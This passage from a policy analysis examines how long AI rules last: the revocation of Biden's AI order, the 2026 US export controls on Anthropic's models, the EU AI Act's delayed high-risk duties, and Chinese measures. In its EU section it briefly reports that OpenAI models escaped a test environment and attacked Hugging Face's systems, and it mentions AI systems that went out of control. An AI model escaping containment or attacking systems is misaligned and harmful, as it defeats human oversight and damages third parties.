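*EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Maeder, 2014) followed 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003. Some remained in their original form for several years, while the EU revised others soon after adopting them. Major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted. *Measuring and explaining regulatory reform in the EU* (Justesen and Citi) examined 169 pieces of legislation in eight sectors from 1984 to 2012. It found that reform depended on the number of coalitions that could win a vote in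 the Council and on the number of member states. An observer of the AI Act should therefore watch elections in the member states as well as the Act's review dates.

According to Ovádek's *Legislative Output of the European Union* (2026), the EU and its predecessors have produced about 190,000 legal acts, of which about 45,000, or 24 percent, are in force. Most EU acts implement other laws, and many have a short-lived purpose, so this figure is of little help in judging how long a law like the AI Act will last.

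None of this directly tests whether statutes outlast executive orders. Lowande and Poznansky write that research has not explicitly examined the relative durability of legislative and executive policies. The procedural reasons for expecting statutes to last longer are strong, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. Any measurement would have to account for the tendency of Congress and presidents to act on different subjects.

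### What an observer could have expected in 2023

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, a foreign ministry could have used the historical rates to estimate how likely it was to be revoked. The order mainly directed agencies to write guidance, collect information and draft rules, so it counted as reversible. Republicans held the House, so it also counted as issued under divided government. Given those two facts, Lowande and Poznansky's simplest model gives the following chances of revocation in the 2025 to 2029 presidential term.

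| Result of the 2024 elections | Chance of revocation |
|---|---|
| **Democratic president and Congress** | 13% |
| **Democratic president, divided government** | 17% |
| **Republican president and Congress** | 20% |
| **Republican president, divided government** | 15% |

The differences between the rows are too uncertain to rely on. A ministry that thought all four results equally likely would have put the chance of revocation at about 16 percent and the chance of survival at about 84 percent, which happens to be close to the 80 percent in the invented example of the Chinese ministry. If the order had committed assets, the chance of revocation under a Republican president and Congress would have been about 10 percent instead of 20 percent.

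There were reasons to think 16 percent was too low. In the model with control variables, the odds of revocation rise by about 0.7 percent a year, so an average over eight decades understates the risk for a recent order. Biden had also revoked dozens of Trump's orders in 2021, which suggested that presidents were becoming quicker to undo their predecessors' orders.

A bigger problem is that the average comes mostly from orders that few people cared about, and disputed policies have a very different record. The "Mexico City policy", which President Reagan introduced in 1984, denies American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. By 2023 the presidency had changed parties five times, and each time the new president reversed the predecessor's position within days. A ministry that put the AI order in this category would have expected a Republican president to revoke it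 almost at once.

When Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, it was not obvious that a president from the other party would revoke it. Trump had signed two orders on AI, in 2019 and 2020, and Biden had left both in force. Two cases are limited evidence, but they showed that orders on AI could survive a change of party. The risk of revocation became much clearer in December 2023, when Trump promised to cancel Biden's order.

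Suppose the ministry then gave the Republicans an even chance of winning, and put the chance of revocation at 80 percent under a Republican president and 5 percent under a Democratic one. The overall chance of revocation would be about 43 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they are based on what the ministry knew about this order. The historical average would have greatly understated the risk of revocation.

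President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, on a single day in January 2025, compared with eleven of Obama's orders in all of 2017. If large-scale revocation is now normal when the presidency changes parties, the 74 percent survival rate is out of date, and a foreign government should expect even fairly obscure orders to be at risk.

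## US executive action on frontier AI since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in force for a little under 15 months, from 30 October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It required less of AI developers than its reputation suggests, and some of the work it started continued after it ended. Less than 17 months after the revocation, the Trump administration forced an American company to withdraw its two most advanced models.

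### What the first order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) mainly required AI companies to report information and did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of certain powerful models report their training plans and their defences against sophisticated attackers. Developers also had to report who held a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one.

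The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

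The order's general reporting threshold was ten times the EU's, and no publicly known model had reached it in October 2023. The risks the order named were fairly good evidence that the Biden administration feared a catastrophe. The reporting requirement was weaker evidence, because reporting slows a developer very little and an unconcerned government could have asked for the same reports.

Biden had no AI safety statute to rely on, so he based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the country's defence. The Commerce Department used this power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier AI models.

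In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold but covered only clusters with networks of at least 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The order had set that figure at 100. The comment period closed on 11 October, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

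The order's legal basis made its purpose harder to interpret from abroad. To use the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department had to justify safety reports on grounds of military supply. It argued that American defence companies would need to build these models into their products to stay competitive, and that the government had to know whether to stimulate the models' development. It also wanted to learn about dangerous capabilities that terrorists or foreign adversaries might use. A Chinese official could reasonably have read the proposal as a survey of military suppliers.

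The order also used emergency economic powers to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The Chinese government had even less reason to see this requirement as American self-restraint.

### What revocation ended and what survived

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order and told White House officials to review what agencies had done under all the orders it revoked, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025) required three of the president's advisers to review every action taken under Biden's AI order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Where this would take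 time, they had to grant all available exemptions until it was done. Actions that did not conflict with the policy could stay, and the order did not require officials to publish a list of those they kept.

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| **Developers' reports to Commerce** | Ended in January 2025 |
| **Memos on how agencies use and buy AI** | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
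| **Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders** | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
| **AI Safety Institute** | Commerce renamed it in June 2025 and changed its mission |
| **Testing agreements with companies** | Continued, and Commerce signed more in 2026 |
| **Export control on model weights** | Unenforced since May 2025 |

The revocation of Biden's order ended its reporting duty, the part that had applied most directly to frontier developers. The government still had the answers to the 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegates the Act's powers to Commerce also remained in force. A later president could therefore order the same survey again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, whose main powers expire every few years.

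The two memos concerned the government's own use of AI. Their replacements emphasized rapid adoption more but kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A foreign government worried about frontier models would have learned little from either version.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

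In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI continued to test models with the companies' consent. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the department announced agreements with frontier developers for CAISI to test their models before release.

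The voluntary agreements survived while the mandatory reports did not, the opposite of what one would expect from legal form alone. The agreements probably lasted because they demanded so little. They also did not depend on Biden's order, and they gave the new administration information about American models without forcing it to defend a regulation.

On the first day of his second term, Trump left in force two orders that Biden had signed that month, one on AI data centers and one on cybersecurity, as Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) noted at the time. He amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025 and revoked the data center order in July, a change recorded in the US Code notes that CustomsMobile reproduces.

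The export control on model weights came from a final agency rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, so the new administration could not cancel it simply by signing an order. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior Commerce official instead told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that its formal repeal was still only on the government's list of planned rules. The rule formally outlasted Biden's order, but companies could ignore its new requirements within four months of publication.

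A president cannot revoke state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered lawsuits and funding conditions against them, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025).

### The turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

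David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing.

Trump signed a milder version of the draft order on 2 June. The draft had reportedly asked developers to share their models with the government up to 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30. The final order kept the rest of the draft's design, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

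*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. One clause states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The framework does not cover biological weapons or loss of human control, both of which Biden's order named. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

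Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, another of its new models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the unrestricted hacking capabilities. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, saying it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

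The letter took effect without a new rule or any public comment. It cited two existing powers:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation under which Commerce can require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

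On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared the model for broad release about 12 days later.

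### Licensing without a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can use them. He says companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Congress has not explicitly authorized the president to do any of this.

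The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had published the same argument in June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the withdrawal of Fable and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the June order really established compulsory preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in individual companies.

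Just Security took the disclaimer in the June order more seriously. It argued that an administration could not lawfully require licences without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing. This is a good reason to doubt the system would survive a determined legal challenge. But Commerce cited existing statutory powers in its letter to Anthropic, and it withdrew the letter less than three weeks later, soon after the lawsuit began. If companies comply because they fear a similar letter, the government may seldom have to defend its authority in court.

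"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the system in June and July 2026, since two leading developers held back models because of what the government wanted. It is harder to say how the system has worked after that, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued to enforce its request for information about the framework.

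By October the framework's basic terms were still unknown. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that runs its own safety tests would especially want the last question answered.

Secrecy removes much of the framework's value as a signal. Foreign governments cannot tell whether it would stop a dangerous model or only delay one for a month, and they might not notice if Washington relaxed it. They can still observe releases. OpenAI announced the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the reason, so outsiders learned more from it than they could from the unpublished framework.

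### Bills to put these powers in statute

Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded in May that stability in AI policy would have to come from Congress, at least while a few calls could change the president's mind. They also warned that if the government had no orderly process when a serious cyber threat arrived, it would improvise under pressure and overreach. The letter to Anthropic followed less than three weeks later.

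Several bills would give executive control a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access to items already under export control. Mayer Brown takes this bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked the power it used in June. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and the draft Great American AI Act includes security testing of frontier models.

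The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which includes renewable emergency orders, as early attempts at this. Congress had passed neither bill by October 2026.

Writing a presidential power into law would not necessarily make American policy more predictable. If Congress authorised the president to suspend dangerous models, an unconcerned successor could choose never to use that authority. A statute that puts duties on developers, such as the federal testing programme that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would still apply under that successor, though enforcement might weaken.

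The proposed limits on the president could still make it clearer to other countries why a model was restricted. At present a president can restrict a model to protect the public, to deny technology to China or to punish a company, and outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. If the president had to publish reasons and defend them in court, the last two motives would be harder to disguise as safety. A foreign government could then be more confident that the president suspended a model out of fear that it was dangerous.

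### What foreign governments could learn from the sequence

Biden's order arguably gave foreign governments almost no lasting guide to how the United States would act. Developers' duty to report ended within 15 months, and the rule that would have made reporting routine never took effect. Anyone in Beijing who had counted on the American government to keep receiving safety test results by law would have been mistaken.

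Biden's AI safety order was still evidence of what his administration feared when he signed it, and its revocation was evidence of the Trump administration's views. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, so partisanship alone might explain the decision. But he left the orders on data centers and cybersecurity in place and issued a new AI policy three days later, which makes it more likely that he objected to the safety order in particular.

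A second interpretation is that each order accurately reflected the concerns of the government at the time, and that the events of 2026 showed deregulation by order to be just as reversible as regulation. The claim about reversibility is well supported. No election came between the revocation and the letter to Anthropic, and Trump did not have to revoke his 2025 order first, because an order that removes restrictions does not stop a president from imposing new ones.

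On 2 June Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, and on 12 June his Commerce Secretary demanded a licence. Anyone who relied on the order's text would have misjudged American policy within two weeks. The cancelled ceremony in May also showed that the administration was divided and that the order's fate depended partly on who had spoken to the president last. Such an order is weaker evidence of what the government as a whole wants than one produced by a settled process.

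It is also unclear which concern motivated the export controls. Washington may have feared a catastrophic cyberattack, or wanted to keep a valuable capability from China. Its quarrel with Anthropic may also have played a part, since the Defense Department had been fighting the company in court over an attempt to label it a supply chain risk. If the Chinese ministry in the earlier example thinks that a government worried about catastrophe would have sent the letter 30 percent of the time, and one with only the other motives 20 percent of the time, it should raise its estimate that Washington was worried about catastrophe only from 50 to 60 percent.

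The delay to GPT-5.6 is somewhat better evidence. The administration had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, and the restriction kept the model from most Americans as well as foreigners. But the delay lasted less than two weeks, so even a mildly concerned government might have asked for it.

Some foreign analysts focused more on access than on safety. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis in the newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy examined what American controls meant for other countries' access to frontier models and for their AI sovereignty. A government that is also more concerned with access may respond to American caution by building its own models faster.

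In 2026 a new capability seems to have changed the conduct of a sitting government, a possibility missing from the ministry's example, where a country's concern changes only when a new government takes office. A ministry that had forecast four years of indifference from the January 2025 revocation would have been wrong in the second year. If models keep improving, such surprises seem more likely to increase a government's concern than to reduce it, and orders that remove safety rules could prove less durable than orders that impose them, though only one case supports this so far.

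## The delay of the EU AI Act

In July 2026 the EU postponed the largest part of its AI Act, six days before the first duties in that part were due to apply. This was the first serious test of the Act's durability. The postponed duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. The EU did not postpone the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk, those on developers of the most capable models, and it began enforcing them on 2 August as planned.

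### Eight months from proposal to law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, followed in August 2025. Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products a year later.

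In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal would have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, depending on when technical standards and testing bodies were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

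| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **19 November 2025** | The Commission proposes the delay |
| **26 March 2026** | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| **7 May 2026** | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| **16 June 2026** | Parliament approves it |
| **29 June 2026** | The Council approves it |
| **24 July 2026** | The EU publishes the regulation |
| **27 July 2026** | The regulation enters into force |
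| **2 August 2026** | Original start of the first high-risk duties |

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The member states' ambassadors approved a deal on 13 May. Two parliamentary committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament voted 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

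Supporters of the original timetable could have kept it without winning a vote by holding up the talks until August, when the high-risk duties would have begun automatically. Yet fewer than one in ten of the members who took part in the final vote opposed the text. Even strong supporters of the Act may have thought it unreasonable to enforce duties that companies did not yet know how to meet.

### What changed and what stayed

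The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved some dates and left others alone.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
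| **Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material** | None | 2 December 2026 |
| **Duties on general-purpose models** | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Enforcement of the general-purpose duties** | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment also narrowed the high-risk rules. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. The high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. It must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply.

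One of the duties that the EU softened was already in force, which shows that a rule can be weakened even after it takes effect. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.

Part of the delay's effect is permanent. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment makes clear that selling a single unit before the start date exempts later units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring system in early 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The original dates would have required it to comply from the first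 sale.

Other changes made the Act stricter. The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained sole responsibility for many AI systems made by the same company group as their underlying model. The Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order the company to keep documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

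### The duties on the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Biden's executive order named similar dangers.

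The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The AI Office could not punish violations for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

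The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

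In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control.

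It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, points out that the model behind the attack was still in internal testing. The Act's duties might therefore not have applied to it, however dangerous it was. Even if the Act survives intact, it may not cover the most dangerous period in a model's development. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute the Act's reach in the October inquiry.

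The AI Office is also small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure, 40, for staff working on AI safety. According to Lawfare, the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process, so a later majority could underfund the office without amending the Act.

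### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The official reason was that the technical standards were late. Without them, companies had no agreed way to show that a system was accurate or secure enough. Many governments were not ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025.

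This explanation is convincing for the dates. The Commission's original plan, which tied the delay to the standards, also supports it. Under that plan, the duties would have started earlier if the standards arrived sooner, and a government that only wanted to drop the duties would have had less reason to propose this. But late standards do not explain why the EU took machinery out of the high-risk rules or softened the duty on staff training. For the training duty, the regulation cites the burden on companies, especially small ones.

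European leaders were open about their wish to help business. Marilena Raouna, a minister in Cyprus, which then chaired the Council of the EU, called the amendment a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Council's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the change to 2024, when reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi warned about Europe's economic weakness and EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution".

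In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, also asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The EU eventually delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models, so industry pressure was probably one cause among several.

The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. The Trump administration has repeatedly criticised the EU's digital rules, a dispute described in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But most developers of frontier models in the European market are American, so Washington had more reason to object to the duties on those models than to rules on machinery or hiring software. If its pressure had decided the outcome, the EU would more likely have postponed the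 duties on general-purpose models. American criticism may still have made European politicians more willing to cut regulation in general.

### Retreat or adjustment

Critics on both sides attacked the change. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider digital package, which also covered data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They saw the "technical streamlining" as a disguised attempt to dismantle protections that had taken years to win.

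Some business leaders thought a delay would barely help, since companies would face the same duties a little later. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, declined to support the companies' call for a pause in 2025 because it did not go far enough. He wanted the EU to rewrite its rules on AI and data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) makes a similar point in the amendment's favour, describing it as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

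The civil society groups have the better argument about high-risk systems. A person rejected by a biased hiring program in 2027 will lack the protection the Act promised, and so will others because of the exemption for older systems. Busch's complaint is fair for a manufacturer whose products remain covered, though machinery makers got more than a delay. Neither criticism applies much to catastrophic risk, because the rules on it were not delayed and were given an enforcer.

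### Other EU laws that slipped

The AI Act was one of several laws that the EU delayed. In December 2024 it postponed its law against imports linked to deforestation, days before the law was due to apply, and it postponed the law again a year later. In April 2025 it delayed sustainability reporting for many companies by two years and gave large companies an extra year before they had to check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses. It also gave battery makers two more years to start similar checks.

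These cases make the AI delay weaker evidence that the EU has stopped worrying about AI in particular. A legislature that is also postponing rules on forests, batteries and corporate reporting has probably become less keen on regulation in general.

The same cases suggest that the new high-risk dates could slip again. After postponing the reporting and supply-chain laws, the EU exempted most of the companies they had covered and delayed the supply-chain law a second time. It also postponed the deforestation law again after an initial delay. The AI amendment calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays, but if they are late again, legislators will hear the same arguments for postponement in 2027 that they accepted in 2026.

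### Compared with a one-signature revocation

President Trump ended Biden's AI order in a day, while the EU's amendment delaying the AI Act took 250 days to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force.

| | Biden's AI order | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Time taken** | One day | 250 days |
| **Who had to agree** | The president | The Commission to propose; Parliament and the Council to approve |
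| **Who else gave a formal opinion** | Nobody | The European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the EU's data protection bodies |
| **What was left** | None of the order, though agencies continued some of the work | All but about a fifth of the articles kept their dates |

The last figure is rough. The EU postponed nearly all of 22 articles out of 113, but those 22 contain most of what the Act requires of ordinary businesses, so the delay covers much more than a fifth of the compliance costs. The EU postponed almost none of the duties aimed at catastrophic risk.

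Eight months is also quick for changing a law that took three years to negotiate. Requiring several bodies to agree did little to protect the high-risk duties, because majorities in all of them wanted the delay. Tsebelis's theory of veto players would predict this.

The slower procedure still gave foreign governments time to adjust their plans, because they could read the proposal in November 2025 and follow the votes before anything changed. A government whose own rules matched the EU's high-risk rules could have postponed its rules too. Those who relied on Biden's reporting rules had no such fixed timetable, although Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel the order.

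### Costs that companies had not yet paid

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied to any company. In signalling theory terms, the duties were an installment cost, and no installment had yet been paid. An observer in August 2024 could have judged the Act by how many months of duties companies would face over the next five years. The delay cut that figure from 36 months to 20, or by 44 percent, for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 24 months to 12 for AI in regulated products.

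The delay still did some harm. Legislators had put political effort into passing the Act, and careful companies had already hired staff and reviewed their products, but the delay benefited companies that had waited. More companies may put off preparing next time, and their lack of readiness would then strengthen the case for another postponement.

The larger problem is that the delay makes the next law with a distant start date less credible. Unconcerned governments have more reason to pass a strict law if they can take credit for it today and postpone it before anyone has to comply. In the ministry's example, only 5 percent of them would pass a statute. If that share rose to 15 percent, a statute would raise the ministry's estimate of concern to 73 percent instead of 89, no more than the executive order did. A foreign observer might reasonably give little weight to any safety duty until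 it begins to apply.

The duties for general-purpose AI models had already applied for several months when the EU negotiated the delay. Companies also had a finished code of practice to follow, while the standards for high-risk systems were still missing. The general-purpose duties affect few companies, and one office in Brussels enforces them, rather than authorities in 27 countries. Any of these differences could explain why the EU did not postpone them, so the case only weakly supports the idea that duties are less likely to be postponed once they apply.

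Sparing these duties from the delay was also easier for the EU than it would have been for the United States or China. Europe has few frontier developers, and Mistral, the best known, is well behind the American leaders, so most of the burden falls on foreign companies. If an EU that feared a catastrophe would have spared the duties 90 percent of the time, and one without that fear 60 percent of the time, the Chinese ministry should raise its estimate of the probability that the EU fears a catastrophe only from 50 to 60 percent. The EU takes some risk by enforcing the rules against American companies while Washington objects, and a fine on one of them would be stronger evidence of its concern than the requests for information.

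Chinese coverage focused more on the duties still on schedule than on the postponed ones. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, opened with the wider enforcement and mentioned the postponement near the end. 高, writing for a Chinese business newspaper, described a new phase of "substantive enforcement" and noted that the rules also bind companies outside the EU. 虎嗅网 advised Chinese developers to build compliance into how they train and test models. These writers treated the Act mainly as rules that Chinese companies might have to obey, and paid little attention to whether Europe was sincere.

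## Chinese administrative measures and company pledges

China's AI rules have a weaker legal form than the EU's AI Act, because ministries issue most of them and can rewrite them without the legislature. Company pledges have no legal rank. Yet some Chinese rules and company pledges have lasted longer than Biden's executive order did. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and were still central to its system of AI regulation in June 2026. In September 2023 the American developer Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and kept the promise in its policy for 29 months before dropping it.

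### The legal rank of China's AI rules

The highest-ranking Chinese rules are laws, which the national legislature or its Standing Committee passes. Next come the State Council's administrative regulations, then the ministries' departmental rules. A departmental rule cannot impose new duties on companies without a basis in a law or a State Council decision. It can set only small fines, generally no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

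| Rule | In force since | Legal rank | Main demand on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation algorithms** | March 2022 | Departmental rule | Register influential algorithms |
| **Deepfakes** | January 2023 | Departmental rule | Label content and check users' identities |
| **Interim Measures for generative AI** | August 2023 | Departmental rule | Pass a safety assessment and register before public release |
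| **Labelling of AI-generated content** | September 2025 | Agency notice, with a mandatory national standard | Add visible labels and hidden marks |
| **AI article in the Cybersecurity Law** | January 2026 | Law | None in particular |

The Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article is the highest-ranking of these rules but requires the least. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards and strengthening risk monitoring, but it imposes no obligations on developers. A ministry could later cite it as the basis for a stricter rule.

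"Interim" has no fixed meaning in national rule-making. It suggests that the ministries expect to revise a rule, but the rule does not lapse if they never do. China's Interim Regulations on Value-Added Tax took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026. Some local governments do treat the word as a sunset clause. In Hunan province, official documents marked "interim" expire after two years, but that rule does not apply to national measures.

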